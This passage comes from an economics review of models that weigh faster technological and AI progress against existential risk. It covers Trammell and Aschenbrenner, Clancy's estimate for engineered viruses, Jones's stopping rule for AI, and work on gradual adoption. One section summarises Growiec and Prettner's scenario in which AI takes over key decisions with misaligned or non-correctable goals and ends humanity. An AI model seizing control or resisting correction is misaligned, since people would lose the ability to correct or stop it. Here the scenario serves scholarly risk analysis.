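where x is the fraction consumed and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard depends on the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard. This fits a series of experiments that each carry their own risk, however many take place at once. If ζ is above 1, simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments done one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first before starting the second. If ζ is below 1, doing them together is safer.

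If policy does not change, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each technology level. The risk from those levels is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ is 1, and raises risk if ζ is above 1.

The result changes once the planner has begun to spend on safety, because she responds to the higher hazard by spending more. A brief acceleration then lowers risk as long as

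ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the bound is 5. The table shows how briefly doubling the speed of progress changes the risk from the levels society passes through.

| ζ | Risk with policy unchanged | Risk after the planner responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% of before | 50% of before |
| 0.5 | 71% | 54% |
| 1 | 100% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 62% |

The fall in risk requires a large cut in consumption. If ζ is 1 and policy stays the same, doubling the speed of progress doubles the hazard. The planner therefore cuts consumption by about 24 percent for as long as the acceleration lasts, which brings the hazard down to 1.15 times its original level. Since society passes through these levels of technology in half the time, total risk falls by 43 percent. The middle column of the table shows what happens if a government speeds up research without this cut in consumption.

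The bound also tightens as γ rises, although a high γ makes long-term survival possible. When γ is high, a small loss of consumption hurts a great deal, so the planner responds less to a sudden increase in danger. The bound falls from 5 to 3 if γ is 2, and to 2 if γ is 3.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit this result to brief accelerations. A longer one would change the value of the future, and faster progress doesn't always raise that value when the progress is dangerous. They also show that the looser bound doesn't apply until the planner has begun to spend on safety. Before then, a small acceleration lowers risk only if ζ is below 1.

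### One safety effort for several experiments

The looser bound assumes that safety measures have a property Trammell and Aschenbrenner call nonrivalry, meaning that protecting against one experiment leaves just as much protection against another. Suppose two laboratories each plan a dangerous experiment, and society can halve the risk from an experiment by halving consumption while it takes place. Society has to halve consumption for two periods if the experiments happen one after the other, but gets the same protection in only one period if they happen together.

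The assumption is reasonable for measures such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, because a network can detect a leak from any of ten laboratories about as well as a leak from one. It is wrong for protective suits and sealed rooms, since ten laboratories need ten times as many. Running the experiments at the same time then saves nothing, and paying for all the equipment at once may be a greater burden than spreading the cost over several years.

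Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their function overstates the savings from doing experiments together, and that other plausible models would probably not give the same result. The looser bound therefore shows that policy can reverse the effect of acceleration on transition risk, but gives little reason to expect such a reversal.

### The safest speed

When developing new technology is the only source of danger, the safest choice is to stop completely, because society never reaches the later, riskier levels of technology. Stopping is not necessarily safest when existing technology is also dangerous, since that danger continues after development stops.

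In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk. They write that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted by 2PM, they explain that faster growth lowers state risk, but also raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The two effects may then balance at some finite speed, but the safest speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

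A simple example makes the balance easier to see. Let the state hazard at some technology level be a, and let the transition hazard be b × Ȧ^ζ with ζ above 1. Dividing both by the speed gives the risk per unit of progress:

a/Ȧ + b × Ȧ^(ζ−1)

The first term grows without limit as the speed approaches zero, and the second grows without limit as the speed rises. The sum is lowest at

Ȧ = (a/((ζ − 1) × b))^(1/ζ)

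This is positive whenever a is positive, however small a is.

Suppose existing technology poses a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, development adds 0.4 percent at today's speed, and ζ is 2. Each step that takes a year at today's speed then carries the following risk.

| Speed compared with today | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as fast | 0.05% | 0.80% | 0.85% |
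| The same | 0.10% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| Half | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| A quarter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| A tenth | 1.00% | 0.04% | 1.04% |

In this case society should slow down by half. If development added only 0.025 percent at today's speed, the safest choice would be to go twice as fast. The safest speed is above zero, so a permanent halt isn't the safest choice, but this doesn't show whether progress is currently too fast or too slow. 2PM takes the paper to mean that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but the passages it quotes don't support that reading.

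Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that below the safest speed, faster technological development raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. Above it, further acceleration still raises consumption but also increases risk. Whether a society is above or below the safest speed depends on the relative sizes of state risk and transition risk, and nobody has measured either with much confidence.

### Safety that arrives on its own schedule

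The argument for acceleration assumes that a given technology level is equally dangerous whenever society reaches it. This assumption fails if safety improves with time rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A × x, where A is the technology level and x falls over time as (1 + t)^(−2). The fall in x represents policies and tools that make the world safer each year, which nobody adjusts when technology speeds up.

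If technology grows as (1 + t)^k with k = 0.5, the hazard falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5), so cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. If technology grows faster, with k = 1.5, the hazard falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.5), so cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Comparing the two societies at a technology level of 10 shows why. The slower society reaches that level at t = 99 and the faster one at about t = 3.6, when x is still much higher. The faster society passes through that level about 65 times as quickly, but the hazard it faces there is about 460 times as high, so it takes about seven times as much risk at that level.

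Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that x is largely a matter of policy. If governments tighten safety rules as technology advances, faster progress brings stricter rules sooner. This works for precautions that money and laws can provide quickly, but less well for treaties that take decades to negotiate or studies that must follow people for years to find out whether a product harms them. The more safety depends on slow measures like these, the more the world resembles the example.

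### Progress that isn't balanced

Real policies rarely speed up everything at once. A government might fund research on vaccines, or on the engineering of viruses, without funding both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that choosing between technologies may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down research as a whole. They also say their results cover only faster movement along the path technology would have followed anyway. The results don't cover subsidising a risky invention that nobody would otherwise have made, or bringing risky inventions forward while protective ones arrive at their usual time.

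An earlier version of their model does let the planner direct research toward either consumption or safety, and they use it to study faster population growth instead of faster technology. In their numerical estimates, acceleration doesn't appear to raise cumulative risk in that case either. With more researchers, society follows roughly the same path more quickly, but this still requires someone to divide them sensibly between the two fields.

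The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful research from harmful research for long. In a 1955 essay, he estimated that attempts to keep dangerous science secret succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy (2024), who quotes the essay in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that a delay of several years could be valuable now if AI is about to transform society.

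He gives an example in which the lack of balance does harm. A philanthropist pays for reforms that make universities and public laboratories more productive, and as a result, terrorists learn to engineer deadly viruses several years earlier. AI companies are developing systems that might one day provide a defence, but the reforms don't affect them, so the defence arrives no sooner. Without the reforms, it might have come before the viruses.

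### Policy that isn't optimal

If nobody ever takes precautions, the simulation's hazard grows as fast as technology, and catastrophe is eventually certain at any positive growth rate. Faster growth therefore doesn't change the chance of long-term survival, but it makes catastrophe likely to come much sooner. Starting from today's hazard, society has about a 71 percent chance of surviving the next century if technology grows by 2 percent a year, about 50 percent if it grows by 3 percent, and about 90 percent if it stops advancing.

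Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that something similar can happen even under optimal policy if γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, civilisation would last about 200 more years on average once the hazard settled, compared with more than 900 if society stopped at today's technology level.

More realistically, governments might respond correctly but late. Suppose they follow the planner's rule with a delay of D years, so that today's precautions suit the technology of D years ago. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't work out this case, but their formulas make it possible to do so. In the long run, with the simulation's numbers, the risk taken at each technology level is proportional to

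e^(1.2 × g × D)/g

where g is the growth rate of technology. The exponential term is the cost of outdated precautions, and dividing by g accounts for the time spent at each level.

With a delay of 20 years, the safest growth rate is about 4.2 percent, and doubling growth from 2 to 4 percent still lowers the risk at each level by about a fifth. With a delay of 60 years, the safest rate is about 1.4 percent, and the same doubling of growth more than doubles the risk. If governments are more than about 42 years behind, growth of 2 percent a year is already too fast. The case for acceleration can therefore hold even if governments are quite slow to respond, but not if they fail to respond for generations.

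Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slower progress lowers cumulative risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching stricter safety policy sooner through faster progress. They cite Shulman and Thornley for the view that today's policy is far from optimal.

A failure caused by rivalry between countries could easily last. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the commenter who raised the fear of conquest also argued that countries could have very low existential risk and high consumption if they solved this problem and understood the risks well. On this view, getting richer sooner does little for safety unless the rivalry also ends sooner.

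None of these results is an argument against regulating how people use dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* might be read as opposing any large sacrifice of consumption for safety. But they object to slowing technology as a whole, and they recommend measures against existential risk only if these are well targeted and do little to slow broad technological progress.

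### Clancy's estimate for biology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern the chance of survival, but people also want faster science because it makes them healthier and richer. Clancy weighs these benefits against the danger from engineered viruses. He leaves out risks from advanced AI, partly because companies currently drive AI progress, while universities still make most fundamental advances in the life sciences.

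He first estimates how much science has raised incomes and improved health. He then converts these gains into welfare and compares them with the welfare from giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to that person.

For the costs, he assumes that at some point soon it will suddenly become easier to make deadly viruses, and the annual risk of a biological catastrophe will jump. Faster science brings that date forward. He estimates the size of the jump from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting short-term events, and the others were experts on the risks in question. They debated 59 questions in groups and could revise their answers. He uses their median estimates of the chance that a pathogen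 will kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

| Pathogen and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

If the new dangers can't end civilisation, faster science is worth having as long as those dangers cause extra deaths each year of less than about 0.15 percent of the population, or 12 million out of 8 billion people. Clancy finds that the forecasts are well below this, and that the result holds under different assumptions about population growth, health and when the danger begins.

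The answer is much less clear if engineered viruses could end civilisation. Clancy estimates that the annual extinction risk implied by the experts' forecasts is 140 times as high as that implied by the superforecasters', while the experts' forecasts of annual mortality are only 20 times as high. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figures and thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare should not want to accelerate science. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans toward, would have to value the future enormously to reach the same conclusion.

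Economists' discount rates give the future a value close to the 100-year threshold. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the future is worth about 53 years of current welfare at a discount rate of 2 percent, and roughly twice that at 1 percent. If the two models' measures are comparable, a planner who trusted the experts might favour faster science at 2 percent and be almost undecided at 1 percent.

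Clancy also considers whether further scientific progress might eventually reduce the danger, in which case faster progress could shorten the dangerous period. The experts' forecasts offer some support for this. Their medians imply that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic of this size falls from about 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050 to about 0.05 percent over the following half-century. The annual chance of a non-engineered one falls from about 0.21 to 0.07 percent. Better medicine could explain both declines. But the forecasters may also have had little idea how the risk by 2100 would differ from the risk by 2050, and just raised their 2050 answers a little.

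## When a planner should stop a risky technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can restrict the use of dangerous technology, but she can't control how far technology advances. In two earlier papers by Charles Jones, the planner chooses when to stop advancing it. Each advance makes people richer but carries some chance of disaster, and the danger ends when she stops. When she should stop depends mostly on L, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption.

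### Growth as Russian roulette

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2016, imagines a society in which each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction ḡ, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. Without research, consumption stays the same and nobody is in danger. Each generation cares only about itself, so it does research as long as

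ḡ > π/(1 − π) × L

If γ, the curvature of utility, is below 1, L levels off at 1/(1 − γ) as people get richer, and a society that finds research worthwhile at that value never stops it. If γ is 1 or higher, L keeps rising, so at some level of consumption even a tiny risk is too much and growth ends.

For example, suppose each advance raises consumption by 2 percent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster. Research is worthwhile until L reaches about 20. If L is 6 today and γ is 2, society stops when it is about three times as rich as today, after running a total risk of disaster of about 5 percent. With log utility (γ = 1), L rises so slowly that society stops only when it is about a million times as rich, and the total risk is about one half.

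Log utility made eventual catastrophe certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but here society can escape it by stopping.

### Research that saves lives

Some inventions make people safer, so Jones also builds a richer model with two kinds of research. Scientists and workers divide their efforts between ordinary consumption goods and life-saving ones, such as vaccines, airbags and pollution filters. When the supply of life-saving goods per person rises by 1 percent, mortality falls by η percent. Here η is the effectiveness of spending from the one-period rule, though Jones calls it β in this model.

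As society gets richer and safer, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. If γ is above 1 + η, the rising value of life outweighs the fall in preventable deaths, and the share of people making consumption goods shrinks towards zero. If γ is below 1 + η, people move into making consumption goods instead.

US mortality fell by 1.2 percent a year between 1960 and 2007, while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. Even if spending caused the whole decline, η would be only about 0.3, so a γ above about 1.3 would be enough to shift research towards saving lives. For γ between 1.5 and 2, Jones finds that consumption would eventually grow at 33 to 79 percent of the rate society could achieve.

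US research spending shows signs of such a shift. Health's share rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. But Jones acknowledges that health research may have followed health spending, which could have risen for other reasons.

Consumption growth slows in this model but never stops, because new consumption goods lead to deaths only indirectly, by taking scientists and workers away from life-saving work. In the roulette model, a pure case of transition risk, the danger comes from research itself, so the only way to be safe is to stop research.

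### The stopping rule for AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same reasoning to an AI system that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a hazard rate δ while it is in use. The planner chooses T, the number of years to use it. If society survives, people keep the consumption they have reached for ever. To keep the problem simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as happening at once, so the planner maximises

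e^(−δT) × u(C₀ × e^(gT))

where C₀ is consumption today. Another year of use costs δ × u(C), the chance of catastrophe times the welfare that would be lost. It gains g × C × u′(C), the welfare from the extra consumption. The two are equal when u(C)/(C × u′(C)), which is L, satisfies

L = g/δ

The planner should therefore stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. Her discount rate doesn't affect this rule, because the gain and the loss are both permanent.

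Jones puts L at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. He assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, and that the hazard is 1 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the planner should stop when L reaches 10.

1. With log utility, L rises by 1 whenever the logarithm of consumption rises by 1. An increase from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
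2. With γ = 2, L + 1 is proportional to consumption. It has to rise from 7 to 11, so consumption grows by only 57 percent. This takes about four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is about 4 percent.

If the hazard is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says both hazard rates are "completely made up". Applying his rule to other hazard rates, and to the γ of 1.5 from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, gives the following years of use and total chances of extinction.

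| Hazard per year | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 51 years, 5% | 27 years, 3% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 20 years, 10% | 11 years, 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 8 years, 8% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 1.6 years, 2% | 0.9 years, 1% |
| 2% | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

With log utility, the planner accepts a greater total risk when AI is safer, because she uses it for so much longer. With γ = 2, the total risk is at most about 5.5 percent at any hazard rate.

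People's choices would also depend on their income. With γ = 2, L is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average. She would want to use the AI even at a hazard of 2 percent, until her consumption reached about 86 percent of today's average. A rich person facing the same extinction risk would refuse to use it.

### Why longer lives change the answer

AI might also cure diseases. In a second model by Jones, the planner chooses once between ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and AI that brings faster growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, that rate either stays the same or halves, and halving it would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept.

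| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 and L is 6, people already get six sevenths of the welfare that any amount of consumption could give them. Infinite consumption would add the last seventh, but ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway, in discounted terms. A planner should therefore accept an existential risk of at most one fourteenth, or 7.1 percent, in exchange for infinite consumption.

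The gains from longer lives aren't subject to this ceiling. The planner discounts future welfare at a net rate of 2 percent a year, half of which comes from mortality. Halving mortality lowers the net rate to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of welfare worth a third more. With γ = 2, this would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if AI didn't speed up growth.

Giving more weight to the future makes this effect much stronger. Jones lowers the discount rate so that the net rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if mortality halves.

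These high figures depend on how the planner counts people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster permanently. If births fell enough to leave the population unchanged, the planner would gain nothing from longer lives, and the 29 percent in the table would fall back to 4.9 percent. A selfish person who discounted her own future at 1 percent a year would still accept 29 percent, because she would expect to live longer.

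In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tries several ways of valuing a larger population. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when each extra person counts fully and 8 percent when extra people count for much less as the population grows. Harsimony also warns that a planner who repeatedly took such gambles would eventually ruin society.

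A series of individually acceptable gambles can add up to near-certain extinction only if welfare can grow without limit. Suppose one gamble would raise society's expected welfare from U₀ to U₁ and another would raise it from U₁ to U₂. The planner accepts the first if the chance of survival is at least U₀/U₁, and the second if it is at least U₁/U₂. The chance of surviving both is then at least U₀/U₂, the same minimum she would require for a single gamble that raised welfare from U₀ to U₂. With γ = 2 and Jones's original discount rate, even infinite consumption and the end of all ordinary deaths would justify a total risk of only about 54 percent. But if population growth can make welfare arbitrarily large, the acceptable total risk approaches 100 percent.

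Jones also assumes that without AI, mortality stays at 1 percent a year forever. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality in 50 years anyway, the 29 percent figure falls to about 20 percent.

Another objection is that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people would disagree. If the planner counted extinction as twice as bad, every figure in the table would halve.

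### Extinction after an AI takeover

Jones assumes that extinction happens immediately or not at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also consider AI that destroys humanity long after people begin to rely on it. They describe the future as a series of four questions.

1. Does anyone build transformative AI?
2. Does it take over the most important decisions?
3. Are its goals misaligned, meaning incompatible with human flourishing?
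4. If its goals are compatible at first, is it non-corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct them when circumstances change?

Humanity is doomed if the answers to the first three questions are all yes, or if the AI takes over with good goals that later go wrong and can't be corrected. If each answer has a 50 percent chance of being yes, the chance of doom is 0.5³ + 0.5⁴, or about 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways this could happen. The AI might not care about people at all, or it might provide only some of what they need and neglect the rest, such as fresh water. Its idea of what is good for people might include something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. Its rapid growth might have side effects it fails to control. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

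In this model, fast growth requires a takeover because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner therefore has to choose between 1.75 percent growth without the danger and much faster growth with it. This assumption rules out a middle course in which people keep control and the economy still grows quickly.

Their main results assume that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and that the planner discounts the future at 3 percent. With log utility, she would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. With γ = 1.5, she would accept only up to 0.28 percent, and with γ = 2, about 0.001 percent. They conclude that with a realistic γ, the planner would almost always reject transformative AI unless it was nearly certain to be safe.

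The figures for γ above 1 are far too low, however, because of the units used for consumption. Growiec and Prettner say they measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, at which life is barely worth living. But their results imply people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which suggests they entered annual consumption in dollars. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million, instead of Jones's $250,000. Solving their equations with L = 6 gives quite different answers.

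| Danger | Limit with γ = 1.5, as published | Limit with γ = 1.5 and L = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate extinction | 0.28% chance | 16% chance |
| Certain extinction at a later date | No sooner than 196 years | No sooner than 63 years |
| Extinction after 50 years, with a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction | 1.2% chance | 68% chance |

A γ of 1.5 doesn't by itself make the planner nearly as cautious as the published figures suggest, though she would still reject some gambles.

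Growiec and Prettner also study dangers that grow with consumption, C, using two hazard functions:

δ = b × ln C

δ = δ_max × (1 − e^(−k(C − 1)))

In the first hazard function, b sets the strength of the danger, and the hazard rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, without limit. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept no measurable value of b. In the second, the hazard approaches a ceiling, δ_max, at a speed controlled by k, which is set at 0.00005. The planner would accept a ceiling of about 0.009 percent a year with γ = 1.5 and 1.7 percent with log utility. The choice of units affects these results too. If consumption starts at 47,000, the second hazard starts at 90 percent of its ceiling, so it hardly grows.

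They also ask how much the planner would pay to make AI safe if nobody could stop it. Even with log utility, she would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in their example grows by 30 percent a year, so people would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years.

### What if stopping isn't safe?

Jones's stopping rule assumes that consumption stays constant once the planner stops using AI. But the rest of the economy could keep growing, which would make stopping more attractive. Suppose ordinary growth continues at 2 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 2 percent. With a hazard of 1 percent a year and log utility, she should use the AI for only about 10 years instead of 40. With γ = 2, she shouldn't start unless the hazard is below about 0.6 percent a year.

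The rule also assumes that the danger disappears when development stops, but a society that stands still can face state risk from the technology it already has. Let h be the hazard that remains after stopping, and let δ be the total hazard while society advances. The planner faces h either way, so only the difference counts against continuing. If consumption stays constant after she stops, the rule becomes

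L = g/(δ − h)

Suppose growth is 10 percent and the total hazard is 1 percent, but half of that hazard would remain after a halt. The planner should then continue until L reaches 20 instead of 10, which takes 11 years instead of four and a half if γ = 2. If stopping doesn't reduce the hazard at all, she should never stop.

This version of the rule works only if the remaining hazard, h, doesn't depend on when the planner stops. If more advanced AI is more dangerous to live with, going further leaves society with a permanently higher hazard. Suppose that h starts at 0.5 percent a year and rises in proportion to consumption, and that the discount rate is 2 percent. The planner should then stop when L reaches 4, so if L is already 6, she shouldn't start. The same remaining hazard can therefore be a reason to continue or never to start, depending on how further development changes it.

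A halt may be temporary. If people resume using the AI after 20 years and it is as dangerous as before, the halt has only postponed the risk. A halt does more good if they use the time to learn how to make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to Jones's model. In 2025 he reported an error in his code and said the corrected version made a pause the best choice in some cases.

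Enforcing a halt is harder still. Jones leaves aside how anyone could shut AI down, and harsimony calls a collective decision about it "a big if". Growiec and Prettner doubt that people would leave such a profitable technology unused for long, and they point out that a halt in the United States would fail if China and others carried on. They also think the decision may fall to a few politicians and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

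Under the rule with h, a country acting alone should stop much later than a planner who could stop every country. Suppose the country causes a tenth of a total hazard of 1 percent a year, and other countries would continue whatever it did. Stopping would then remove only 0.1 percentage points of hazard, so the country should continue until L reaches 100. With γ = 2, that takes about 27 years, while the planner would stop after four and a half years.

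## Delaying adoption while the dangers are still unknown

Jones's planner knows the hazard from the start, so she learns nothing by waiting. A real planner has only a rough idea of the danger, and in a few years she may know much more. If she delays a technology until then, people go without its benefits. Whether the delay is worth it depends on whether people could give the technology up after adopting it and whether anyone would learn anything by waiting.

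### The value of keeping a choice open

A hypothetical technology can be used in each of two periods, and each period of use brings society a benefit of 1 unit. There is a 30 percent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case each period of use also does 3 units of damage. On average, a period of use is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1. Between the two periods, scientists will learn for certain whether the technology is harmful. Without discounting, the planner's choices are worth the following amounts.

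1. If she adopts it now and nobody can undo that, she expects 0.1 in each period, or 0.2 in total.
2. If she waits and adopts it only if it proves safe, she expects 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
3. If she adopts it now and can drop it later, she expects 0.1 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, or 0.8 in total.

When adoption is irreversible, waiting is worth 0.5 more than adopting now. Economists call this gain "option value" because it comes from keeping a choice open until better information arrives. The gain disappears if people can easily give the technology up, or if no information is coming, since the planner would then lose a period's benefit and face the same gamble later. The planner doesn't have to dislike risk for this to hold, because the example only compares averages.

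If adoption is irreversible, she should still wait even if the scientists might miss a real harm, as long as their chance of detecting it is above one in six.

### Why adoption should be gradual

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. They suggest secondary schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove language models from classrooms even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

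Nobody knows in advance whether there will be a disaster. Each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming, whether or not anybody is using the technology.

At any moment, a sector should use the new technology if the extra output it gets now is greater than the expected loss from being trapped. That expected loss is the chance that the disaster strikes now, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times what the sector would lose if it were stuck for good. This last amount includes the old technology's output and any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

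In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1 percent. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Solving their formula at two growth rates of the new technology gives these shares of sectors that should be using it.

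| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The sectors that would suffer the least net damage adopt first, and each time the danger halves, the limit on acceptable damage roughly doubles. Since the danger falls by nearly the same proportion every year, this limit rises faster and faster.

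Adoption is gradual only if sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman say the reason for gradual adoption is that it gives society time to learn, but under their rule, identical sectors would all wait and then switch on the same day.

### Why a better technology can call for more delay

The last two columns of the table show that, after the first two decades or so, society should adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly, even though it is more productive.

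The reason is that the damage grows with the technology. Discounted at 4 percent, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year is worth about 71 times the first year's loss. If it grows by 3.8 percent, it is worth 500 times the first year's loss. The loss from being trapped is therefore about seven times as large with the faster technology, but by year 40 the immediate gain from using that technology, as a share of its output, is only about 2.4 times as large. Delay also gives up relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

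This result holds only if the damage is at least as large as the technology's output and grows with it. When damage is smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same is true when damage is a fixed amount, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their Online Appendix. They argue that many of the harms people fear from AI would grow with its abilities, which is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation.

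The result also depends on how the planner values extra wealth. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed for simplicity that she is risk-neutral, which means γ is zero and an extra unit of output is worth as much to the very rich as to the poor. If γ were above 1, faster growth would make losing a given percentage of distant consumption matter less, and the argument could support the opposite conclusion.

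| Result | What it depends on | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sectors should wait | They may be unable to switch back | They adopt as soon as the new technology is more productive |
| Adoption spreads gradually | Sectors differ, here in the damage they would suffer | They all switch at once |
| Faster growth calls for slower adoption | Damage is large and grows with the technology | Faster growth calls for faster adoption |

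Because sectors differ, a single rule for the whole economy works badly. A tax on every use of the technology makes all firms wait longer, but it doesn't change which adopt first. Firms adopt early when they expect little damage to themselves, even if their customers or neighbours may suffer a great deal. A social media company, for instance, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy.

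Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors that could do little damage to society choose freely whether to adopt the technology, while the others have to wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, which is difficult while the dangers are unknown, but she would need to know more to set a separate tax for each sector.

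### When only use reveals the harm

So far, the assumption has been that waiting provides information about the dangers whether or not people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that the case for delay is sensitive to this assumption. If harm shows up only when people use the technology, delaying use also delays learning.

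In the two-period example, suppose scientists can't detect the harm in advance. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. A planner who can undo adoption should now use the technology everywhere at once, even if she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful. She expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.6 in the second, because she will know whether to continue. Full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 50 percent. If she learned nothing from using the technology, the limit would be 33 percent.

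Suppose she can't undo adoption. With a 30 percent chance of harm, she should start by adopting the technology in about 58 percent of the economy, then extend it to the rest if no harm appears. This is worth 0.30, compared with 0.20 for adopting it everywhere and 0.10 for waiting a period and then adopting it without having learned anything. With a 35 percent chance of harm, she should try it in about 46 percent of the economy, although she would reject it if she could learn nothing from it.

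Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which studies reveal the harm without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt the technology even if she could learn nothing, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

| How people discover the harm | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
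| --- | --- | --- |
| By using the technology | More adoption | Less for an optimist, more for a pessimist who isn't too worried |
| By studying it in a lab | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

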